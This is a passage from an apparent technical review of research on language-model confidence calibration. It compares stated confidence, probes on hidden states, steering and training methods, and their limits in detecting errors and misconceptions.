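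The study also asked each model to state its confidence in a separate prompt. The stated number correlated with the option probability at only about 0.3 to 0.4 and was worse than it at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It still helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for option probability. Stated confidence therefore contains information about what the model will do that is unrelated to whether it is right.

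Kumaran and colleagues interpret stated confidence and option probability as lossy readouts of one richer internal state. In Gemma, the hidden state just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in option probability. Once the hidden state was known, neither measure helped much in predicting the other. This shows that the hidden state contains most of what the two measures share, but not that it contains a more accurate confidence estimate.

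### Predicting which errors a model can fix

The third paper, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the state at the line break contains useful information missing from the stated number. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

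Stated confidence predicted the model's verdicts on its own wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.737, while token probability did no better than chance (0.481). A probe on the model's hidden state at the line break did much better, with 0.958 in the main analysis and 0.892 in another. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because that state feeds into the later verdict and holds more detail than a ten-point confidence scale can express. The verdict is also the model's own, so predicting it is different from predicting whether the answer is correct.

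A harder test used the 856 wrong answers that the model later changed. About a third of the changes produced a correct answer. Stated confidence barely predicted which ones (0.524), and a combination of outward signals did no better than chance. The probe reached 0.614, a real but small advantage. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.774 against 0.568.

These results are the best evidence that stated confidence omits useful information. Before the model is asked to check its answer, its hidden state contains some information about whether a second attempt will succeed, and its stated confidence does not reflect this.

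### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) provides the strongest support for the different-source explanation. Miao and Ungar looked for two directions in the hidden states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and a linear probe predicted its empirical accuracy over 50 attempts. Another prompt asked the model only to rate its chance of solving the problem, and a second probe predicted that rating.

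In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with empirical accuracy. The second probe predicted the stated ratings even better. The researchers then compared the two probes' weights, a and b, with cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite. The similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the accuracy and confidence directions were almost unrelated.

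Two signals can be related even when their probes have perpendicular weights. For example, if one probe uses only the first number in each hidden state and another uses only the second, their weights are perpendicular, but the probes will still agree if the two numbers rise and fall together across questions. Miao and Ungar addressed this by removing the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence. The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. The most strongly related combinations of the two signals had a correlation of at most 0.40. The signals therefore overlap somewhat, but most of their information is separate.

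The design may exaggerate the separation. The model gave its rating without solving the problem, so the number was closer to P(I know) than to confidence in a particular answer. The hidden states also came from the end of the prompt, before the stage where Kumaran and colleagues found the model evaluating its answer. Calculating the directions instead from differences between high and low groups gave a similarity of 0.26 at one layer.

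When a single prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, that similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. The name doesn't fit the prompt in their appendix, which asks for the rating first, before the model has written any reasoning. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding by Yoon and colleagues that reasoning beforehand can improve confidence.

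*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single direction in a model's internal representations governs how uncertain its wording sounds. This verbal uncertainty correlated only moderately with semantic uncertainty, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers to the same question varies. The mismatch between the two predicted false answers better than semantic uncertainty alone, so a response that sounds certain while the model's answers vary is a useful warning sign.

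### Circuits that raise the stated number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits (groups of components that together produce a behavior) that push stated confidence up. They studied 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

Researchers measured each model's preference for high numbers over low ones just before it wrote its confidence rating. They then replaced the model's wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one and traced which components caused the preference to change. Most of these components were in the middle and later layers, and many of the same ones appeared on all three datasets. Cutting 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

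A control experiment tested whether the circuit responded to the correctness of the answer. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect", and the researchers substituted four other answers. The changes below are averages over many questions:

| Type of substitute | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
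| Correct answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by nearly the same amount whether the new answer was right or wrong. The circuit seems to raise confidence in whatever the model itself said. This fits the earlier findings by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and by Kim and Kang that models overrate their own answers.

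This result may generalize only so far, because Zhao and colleagues kept only questions on which the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. On other questions, where the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit. None of its ten most important components were among the first circuit's top ten. The models' stated confidence may therefore combine a push toward high numbers with some sensitivity to whether the answer is correct.

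The two explanations conflict less than they appear to. Kumaran and colleagues show that a model's stated confidence depends on an internal evaluation of the finished answer. Miao and Ungar, as well as Zhao and colleagues, suggest that stated confidence is driven by factors that have little to do with accuracy. A model could report its internal evaluation fairly directly and still be overconfident, because the evaluation responds to things other than correctness. Nobody has yet tested this by tracing the accuracy direction and the line-break evaluation in the same model on the same answers.

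### Does the model "know it is wrong"?

Papers on probes often conclude that a model knows when it is wrong but doesn't say so. The evidence varies widely with the task and with what the probe has to predict:

| Study | Task | What the probe predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Difficult trivia with four options, before the answer | Whether the answer will be right | 0.59 |
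| Yuan and colleagues | Competition math, after the solution | Whether the solution is wrong | 0.95 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Competition math, after the first step | Whether the solution will be wrong | 0.79 |
| Goel and colleagues | Arithmetic with a planted error | Whether there is a planted error | Above 0.98 |
| Goel and colleagues | Arithmetic with a planted error | Whether the error spoils the final answer | 0.47 to 0.53 |

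The lowest figure for predicting correctness comes from the abstention study, where the hidden state did no better than Gemma's option probabilities (0.62). Once the researchers accounted for stated confidence and option probability, any remaining signal of correctness did not help predict abstention. On these questions, the study found no sign of accurate knowledge that the model failed to express.

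The math results come from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026). The main model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave its wrong solutions an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 it gave its right ones. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.674, far below the probe's 0.95. At the first step, the probe scored 0.79 and a classifier given only the text scored 0.59, so the early signal was not obvious from the wording.

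Several differences could explain the contrast with the trivia result. The trivia probe used a state from before the answer, while the best math probe could use a complete solution. Multiple choice also adds luck, since a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and no internal signal can predict which guesses will be right. The trivia questions came from SimpleQA, where Xi and colleagues' probe ranked answers much worse than on TriviaQA. If a model never learned a fact, its hidden states may do little to distinguish a right guess from a wrong one.

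Probe scores also vary by model. On new math problems, Yuan and colleagues' probes scored 0.72 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.74 for the 7-billion version and 0.85 for a DeepSeek reasoning model. Even for the 3-billion model, a test on 89 problems gave 0.80 after the full solution. The headline figure of 0.95 is therefore a favorable case.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and changed an earlier step to a wrong value. Probes detected the changed values almost perfectly and also detected kinds of error left out of training. But they were no better than chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong.

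The models expressed almost none of this in words. None of the ordinary chat models hedged in any of its 258 answers. When the researchers asked how confident they were, the models mostly gave values at the two extremes, and their answers were wrong about equally often at each extreme.

However, Goel and colleagues trained their probes to find planted errors, not to predict failure. A probe trained on failures might have done better. Their result shows that detecting something wrong in the prompt is different from measuring confidence, which requires estimating the chance of a wrong answer.

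Saying that a model knows it is wrong also suggests that it can use that information. In the self-correction experiment, Gemma could use some of it. It confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it flagged about a third of its errors. In other cases, a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. In the first Kumaran paper, probes could predict correctness from the token after the line break, but steering at that token had no effect on the stated confidence.

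### Error signals that don't correct the answer

A signal is diagnostic if it indicates an error, and causal if changing it changes what the model does. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their error signal to improve math answers.

First, the researchers subtracted the error direction from the hidden states during reasoning, which raised accuracy by at most four percentage points and sometimes lowered it. Second, they sampled up to 12 solutions and chose the one with the lowest error score. With 12 samples, this gave the 3-billion-parameter model 62% accuracy, against 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. Third, they asked the model to try again, which lowered accuracy by three points. Retrying only the answers known to be wrong raised it by just one point.

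The fourth method was activation patching, in which the researchers inserted hidden states from a correct solution while the model generated a new one. Replacing the states lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the old and new states equally lowered it to 0%.

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. The patching result is weak evidence for this, because inserting states from another text can disrupt everything the model was computing, not just its error signal. In the 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the error direction in this test raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, though the number of problems was small. Choosing among samples tests only whether the probe can rank several answers to the same question, which many probes do poorly, so it doesn't test causation either.

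Goel and colleagues had a similar result with a more natural intervention. When their probe detected a planted error, one method had the model redo the earlier step. The probe then still detected an error in 32% to 39% of cases, down from nearly all, but accuracy did not rise to match. Redoing the step made right answers wrong almost as often as it fixed wrong ones. The models got only 23% to 31% of the arithmetic problems right even without a planted error, so removing one error often left others.

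A signal can also cause a model to report an error without helping it find the right answer. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer tokens in the verification prompt with average values, which almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring only the state at the line break recovered about 74% of this ability, so that state can influence the verdict. But it is not necessary for the verdict. Removing it from an otherwise normal run had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer contains much of the same information.

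Most of the conflict between the studies disappears when we separate what a model says about an answer from the quality of the answer itself. Confidence signals can influence the confidence a model states, its verdict on the answer and whether it abstains. Improving the answer requires knowledge or a working method that the model may not have. A developer who wants honest uncertainty only needs the signals to influence what the model says about its answers.

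### Whether steering closes the gap

Miao and Ungar used their two directions to bring stated confidence closer to accuracy. Their method has two stages:

1. A probe estimates the model's chance of solving a problem, and isotonic regression calibrates the estimate.
2. The method looks up the steering strength that usually produces that level of stated confidence and applies it while the model writes its number.

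In one test on math problems, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence averaged 45% without steering and 37% at a steering strength of −0.25. If the probe's estimate for a problem were 37%, the method would use a strength close to −0.25.

On a set of math problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are based on average confidence over 50 samples and accuracy over 50 attempts, so a single stated confidence may be much less reliable. The method also needs a separate run to get the confidence. More importantly, the paper doesn't compare the steered confidence with the probe's own estimate. The improvement depends on that estimate, and a developer who can steer the model can also show the estimate to users directly.

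Zhao and colleagues took a simpler approach and used the same steering strength for every question, to weaken the components that raise confidence. They also compared the results with Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged. The table shows ECE, with the best steering strength in each case:

| Model and dataset | Original confidence | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
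| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-open | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-open | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |

Platt scaling gave better calibration than steering in every comparison. Zhao and colleagues present steering as evidence that they found the right components, not as the best calibration method, and the results support that more limited claim.

Steering can also lower ECE while making confidence scores less informative. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger steering brought average confidence closer to accuracy but made the scores less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

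Ji and colleagues adjusted a model's activation direction for verbal uncertainty (hedging) and reduced confident false answers to short questions by about 30%. Steering can make a model sound less sure, but it can make the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones only if a separate signal, such as a probe's output, determines how much to steer on each question. A developer with such a signal can also train the model to state it.

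## Whether the signals detect errors or only hard questions

Suppose a model answers "York" when asked which city was the first British European City of Culture, and a probe gives that answer a low score. The probe may have detected that the answer is wrong. It may also have learned only that the model often fails on questions about which city first held a title, in which case it would give the correct answer, Glasgow, the same low score. The usual measures can't distinguish these two probes because they pool answers to many different questions.

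A confidence score can reflect how hard a question is without detecting which answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It names the author of a famous novel correctly nine times and the author of an obscure novel correctly once. A scoring rule gives 0.9 to every answer about the famous novel and 0.1 to every answer about the obscure one, whether the answer is right or wrong.

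The model has given ten right answers and ten wrong ones, which makes 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 81 pairs, the right answer is about the famous novel and the wrong one is about the obscure novel, so the rule orders them correctly. In 18 pairs, both answers are about the same novel, so they tie. In the last pair, the right answer is about the obscure novel and the wrong one is about the famous novel, so the rule orders them incorrectly.

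AUROC = (81 + ½ × 18) / 100 = 0.90

The rule's ECE is 0, because 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right and 10% of those scored 0.1 are right. But its AUROC is 0.5 among answers about the same novel. The rule would help a user decide which answers to check, but it could not pick the best of several answers to one question.

A confidence signal can score well by tracking how hard a question is for language models in general, what this particular model knows, or whether this answer is right. Detecting an error means judging the answer. This is separate from self-knowledge, which requires information about the model that an outside observer lacks.

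### Ranking answers to the same question

Xi and colleagues ran this test on their TriviaQA probe. They kept only the questions to which a model had given both right and wrong answers, and calculated AUROC among the answers to each question. This within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. It was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the overall AUROC on every dataset. Ranking the answers by how often the model gave them worked as well as using the probe.

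They also used the probe to choose among sampled answers by taking the one with the highest score. At every layer and for every number of samples, this was about as accurate as majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no probe. Both were far less accurate than a perfect selector, which would be right whenever any of the samples was right. Yuan and colleagues' probe had done worse than majority voting on competition math.

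A within-question AUROC of 0.65 is still better than chance. The test is also demanding, because it includes only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

The way Xi and colleagues fitted the probe may explain part of the weakness. They used about one answer per training question, so the regression had almost no questions with both a right and a wrong answer to compare. It could reduce its loss mainly by separating questions the model can answer from questions it can't.

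The model trained to state the probe's scores had a similar limitation. With 16 sampled answers per TriviaQA question, choosing the most confident answer was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than a vote weighted by confidence. The weighted vote was 0.5 points more accurate than a plain majority vote, a difference too small to be statistically clear.

### Two tests of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a probe specifically to compare answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a score:

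K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The score can be external, such as P(True) or the answer's token probability, or internal, such as the output of a probe. If an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, the paper describes the model as having hidden knowledge.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, pairing its right answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature.

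One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. Gemma's answers received these scores:

| Answer | Correct | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
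| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe put all eight pairs in the right order, but it gave the correct answer "Volvo" only 0.08, so its scores would be poor confidence values. By contrast, the rule in the example of the two novels was perfectly calibrated but could not rank answers to the same question.

The probe had a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On about 7% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

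The practical gain was small. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score gave a correct answer 23.7% of the time on average, compared with 22.0% for majority voting and 44.3% for a perfect selector.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, were more skeptical. They reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results but objected that many of the false statements were absurd, such as one about zebras flying. They made the task harder in two ways. First, they replaced the false statements with ones that the model rated as nearly as likely as the true ones. Second, they used the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, asking each question ten times and keeping only the questions that the model got right about half the time, so that knowing a question's difficulty doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

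With Llama 2 7B at layer 16, the probe's accuracy was 83% on the original statements, 77% on the more plausible ones and 59% on the model's own answers, where guessing would give 50%. The older OPT-6.7B reached at most 58% on its own answers. Adjusting the threshold did not help, and questions from two other datasets gave similar results.

An accuracy of 59% is close to what Xi and colleagues found, and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63 if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The drop from 77% can't all be due to removing differences in difficulty, because the statements also changed from fixed templates to free text.

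Gekhman and colleagues claim that hidden states rank answers better than the model's outputs do, while Servedio and colleagues claim that hidden states rank them poorly. Both claims can be true, because a relative gap of 40% could mean an improvement from 50% of pairs ranked correctly to 70%, which would still leave many errors undetected. The tests also differed in difficulty, since a thousand samples will include many unlikely answers that are easy to reject, whereas Servedio and colleagues kept only questions on which the model was evenly split.

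The two studies are therefore evidence that models have some information about particular answers, beyond the difficulty of the question. They don't support the stronger claim that a model usually has the right answer and fails to output it. As Gekhman and colleagues point out, a probe can classify single statements well merely because the hidden states represent uncertainty, and detecting that an answer is wrong doesn't require having the right one.

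### Predicting errors from the question alone

If a score only detects hard questions, a program without access to the model should be able to do the same job. Ghosh and colleagues included such a program in their audit of Qwen2.5 models. It received only the question and used TF-IDF, a standard method that counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones.

The comparison between word counts and probes used the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC reached 0.65 and stayed there at the next depth tested. On factual questions, this was often the first or second layer. In nine of 11 combinations of model and question group, the probe did no better than the word counts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on popular PopQA topics, the probe's AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.838 for the word counts. PopQA builds its questions from a small set of templates, so a single word such as "occupation"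 can identify the type of question.

Some probes outperformed the word counts, which suggests that they don't merely count words. At their best layers, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 on the factual questions, against 0.81 for the word counts, although choosing the best of 21 depths on the same questions inflates the probes' score. On grade-school math, the word counts' AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, and the early probes beat them for all four models.

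The audit's probes also predict disagreement among sampled answers, not errors. The result is a good reason to distrust claims that a model has already assessed its knowledge in the first few layers. It is much weaker evidence about a probe like Xi and colleagues', which was trained on correctness and applied after the reasoning.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) proposes a way to estimate how much of a detector's performance comes from the question and subtract it from the total. The method is based on Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the factors that contributed to it. Detectors that relied heavily on the question used shortcuts specific to one dataset and failed on others. Those that used information from inside the model generalized better. Testing a detector on unfamiliar questions is therefore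 a practical way to check whether it relies on such shortcuts.

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned estimators used the same shortcut. They compare it to judging a friend who speaks many languages. Someone who knows how often the friend makes mistakes in each language can estimate the chance of an error by recognizing the language from its sound, without understanding what the friend says.

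To test whether the estimator detected errors or only recognized hard questions, the researchers trained a LoRA version on data in which they had replaced the model's answers with incorrect options but kept the original grades. Because the grades no longer matched the answers, this estimator could learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. It did about as well as the researchers' probe, but significantly worse than an estimator trained on the real answers.

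In another test, they trained classifiers on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize a text's meaning) from sBERT and OpenAI. These classifiers also roughly matched the probe, although the embeddings contained nothing about the internal state of the model being judged.

The two results weaken the case for Kapoor and colleagues' probe, because it showed no clear advantage over methods that lacked either the real answers or the hidden states. But the probe used the last layer, which later studies found to be a poor choice. The LoRA estimator passed the test. Much of its performance can come from the question, but it also uses the relation between the question and the answer.

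### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what a model learns from calibration training. They trained each of ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the correct option, which they call the model's accuracy on the question. The training adjusted LoRA matrices and a linear probe on the model's final hidden state. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical exam MedMCQA and a large set of generated arithmetic problems.

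Before training, the models' stated percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the correlation rose to 0.73, with improvements for every model and dataset. Some of the change may be due to the format, because confidence was a written number before training and the output of a probe afterward.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, which measures how strongly the model favors one option, whether or not that option is right:

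consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. Consistency is 0 when the model has no preference and 1 when it always chooses the same option. These invented cases with four options show how it relates to accuracy:

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
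| 0.97 on the right option, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 on every option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.97 on one wrong option, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Plotted against accuracy, consistency forms a U. It is high where the model reliably chooses the correct option, falls to zero where the model is guessing, and is high again where the model reliably chooses the same wrong option.

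The trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA followed this U. It was close to the model's actual accuracy on questions the model nearly always got right and a little too low on those in the middle. On many questions the model nearly always got wrong, it was far too high, and it never fell below 25%, the rate expected from guessing. It correlated at 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with consistency, even though training had rewarded the model for predicting accuracy.

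On arithmetic questions with four options, the same model's confidence instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When the model reliably chose a wrong option, its confidence was low.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. They kept whole categories out of training. For MedMCQA, these were ophthalmology, physiology and skin, all separate subjects. For arithmetic, the test category was easy multiplication, while the training set included harder multiplication and easy addition. A model could learn how well it does on those and apply that to easy multiplication, which is very similar.

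Several further tests fit this account:

- **Other datasets.** Models trained on arithmetic followed consistency more closely than accuracy when tested on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA. Models trained on those two followed consistency on every dataset.
- **Distance.** The researchers measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the closer confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.
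- **Order of learning.** On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence first came to follow consistency. Later in training it followed accuracy, but only on the training questions.
- **Position of the probe.** The last layer's output determines the option probabilities, so a probe there might simply recover consistency from them. With a probe in the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency. It was the close match to accuracy on arithmetic that mostly disappeared.

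They describe consistency as first-person knowledge, since the model obtains it from its own state, and the match to accuracy as third-person knowledge, since an outside observer could learn it from the model's past results. This reverses the usual interpretation, because the confidence that matched accuracy best was the one most like the list of a friend's mistakes in each language. The confidence that carried over to new subjects described how settled the model was on an answer, and a model can be as settled on a false belief as on a true one.

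The study is narrower than its title suggests, because the models predicted their accuracy before answering and without reasoning. It therefore can't show whether a model can find a fault in an answer it has already written. The two signals also differ only moderately on most questions, since a model that strongly favors one option is often right. A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar medical subjects would still be useful.

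### Transfer to other kinds of task

If trained confidence depends partly on past results with similar questions, it should be less well calibrated on a different kind of task. In *Confidence Is Not Universal*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their empirical accuracy and found that calibration did not transfer across task families. Xi and colleagues cite this finding as their reason for restricting their own work to factual questions.

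Transfer works better within one kind of task. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, predictors trained on one dataset improved calibration on another from the same domain, such as factual recall or mathematics, though less than on the original dataset. The paper concludes that the hidden states contain a general form of self-assessment. The result fits that conclusion, but it could also arise because two sets of math problems share the same signs of difficulty.

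Kapoor and colleagues' training data contained almost no questions from the social sciences, yet their LoRA estimator did about as well on those subjects as on others. This is evidence against it having only memorized an error rate for each topic. However, all the subjects came from the same exam, so the form of the questions didn't vary.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* provides the most favorable evidence. Adding its supervised stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning improved AUROC and ECE across eight benchmarks similar to the training data and eight unlike it, in all four confidence formats tested. This need not contradict Jang and colleagues, because calibration can improve on a new task and still be much worse there than on familiar ones.

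The paper also reports that CalibSFT helps a model state higher average confidence on the benchmarks where it is more accurate. This is useful to anyone who gives a model a mixture of tasks, but a model could do it by recognizing only the type of task and nothing about its individual answers.

### What a model knows about itself that others don't

A stricter test of self-knowledge is whether a second model can predict the first model's errors equally well. If it can, the prediction doesn't depend on information that only the first model has. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was better at judging Llama 2 7B's answers than Llama 2 7B was. They conclude that these confidence estimates are probably not specific to the model that gave the answers.

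Another explanation is that Mistral knew more of the answers. A teacher can mark an exam without knowing how the student thinks. The result therefore shows that errors can be detected without self-knowledge, but not that self-knowledge is absent.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a broader comparison of models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness. The same was true without fine-tuning, which the researchers tested in case training had hidden an advantage.

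*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons can miss private information because different models tend to fail on the same questions. Pairs of the three models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. A probe that predicts one model's errors from its hidden states can therefore predict another model's errors too.

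When probes trained on all the questions were compared on the full test sets, a probe on another model's hidden states did about as well as a probe on the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on math. The same probes were then tested only on questions where one model was right and the other was wrong. On factual questions, the model's own hidden states now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. On math, they still had no advantage.

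The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it comes from the model retrieving facts from its own memory, which depends on its particular training. On math, any capable model may be able to detect how difficult a problem is.

This is the clearest evidence of self-knowledge among these experiments, but the ability is narrow. The probes used only the question, so they could detect that a model was likely to recall a fact, but not that a given answer was false. All the probes also did much worse on the questions where the models disagreed. The advantage mostly disappeared on the full test sets, so a developer would gain little from it in ordinary use.

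For someone who only wants to catch errors, it may not matter which model's knowledge the score relies on. Kapoor and colleagues point out that one strong open model, trained on a small set of graded answers, could estimate the confidence of many others, including closed models whose hidden states are inaccessible. Its score would be accurate in the field's usual sense but not faithful, because it would contain no information about the internal confidence of the model that gave the answer.

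## Errors and conditions that defeat every approach

Prompting, probing and training can all produce lower confidence when a model's answers vary from one trial to the next. They do much less when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Xi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B on 1,502 MMLU questions. They asked each question with its four options in four different orders, so that the correct option appeared once in each position, and sampled five answers per order. They then grouped the questions by whether the model's most common answer stayed the same. The table shows average confidence in each group:

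| Source of confidence | Same right answer in every order | Answer changes with the order | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Model trained to state empirical accuracy | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Model trained to state probe scores | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Share of answers that were right | 98–99% | 42–45% | 4–7% |

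All four sources gave higher confidence to the misconceptions in the last column than to the answers that changed with the order, although the answers that changed were right at least six times as often. A user who checked the answers with the lowest confidence first would therefore tend to reach the misconceptions late.

The probe scored these errors lower on average than the reliably right answers, but 0.67 is still far too high for answers that are right 4% of the time. The probe's ECE on MMLU was still only 0.030, because ECE compares averages. A bin of answers scored around 0.67 can be right 67% of the time even if it includes some that the model gets wrong on every trial. Low ECE therefore does not show that a source of confidence can detect misconceptions. Yax and colleagues found a similar failure in models trained to predict their own accuracy, whose confidence on unfamiliar subjects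 followed the consistency of their answers.

### Why a false belief may leave no trace

Azaria and Mitchell expected hidden states to reflect whether a sentence is false because the text after a false sentence usually differs from the text after a true one. That reason no longer applies if the training text repeats an error without correcting it. A model can also learn a false claim because two things often appear together.

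In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied errors of the second kind. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The model produces this error in much the same way as it recalls a fact. The early layers build up information about Obama, the middle layers carry it to the end of the sentence, and the later layers extract a city. If the model has no information about a person, it may still name a plausible city, but the person's name has little effect on its choice.

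Llama 3 8B completed 12,293 sentences and got 3,506 right. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Existing detection methods, including some that use hidden states, separated unassociated errors from right answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69. Training was also less effective on associated errors. When the researchers trained the model to refuse instead of making unassociated errors, it refused in 82% of such cases. After equivalent training on associated errors, it refused in only 33%.

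Associated errors are more common on well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of completions were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among those with the fewest views, the figures were 1% and 94%. Experiments that mostly use questions about obscure subjects may therefore make errors look easier to detect than they are in ordinary use.

Some of the resemblance comes from the sorting rule, which selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as right answers do. Cheang and colleagues partly addressed this by corrupting the hidden states directly, and again found that associated errors behaved like right answers. They did not sort errors by whether the model would repeat them, so an associated error is not necessarily a confident misconception. Their results still offer a good explanation for the high scores in Xi and colleagues'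 experiment, because a probe that mainly detects whether the model is recalling something will give high scores to false beliefs.

### Partial detection of repeated errors

Other studies find that probes detect some repeated errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, where each column compares right answers with one kind of error:

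| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.624 | 0.846 |
| P(True) | 0.684 | 0.802 |
| Variation in meaning across samples | 0.522 | 0.923 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.740 | 0.899 |
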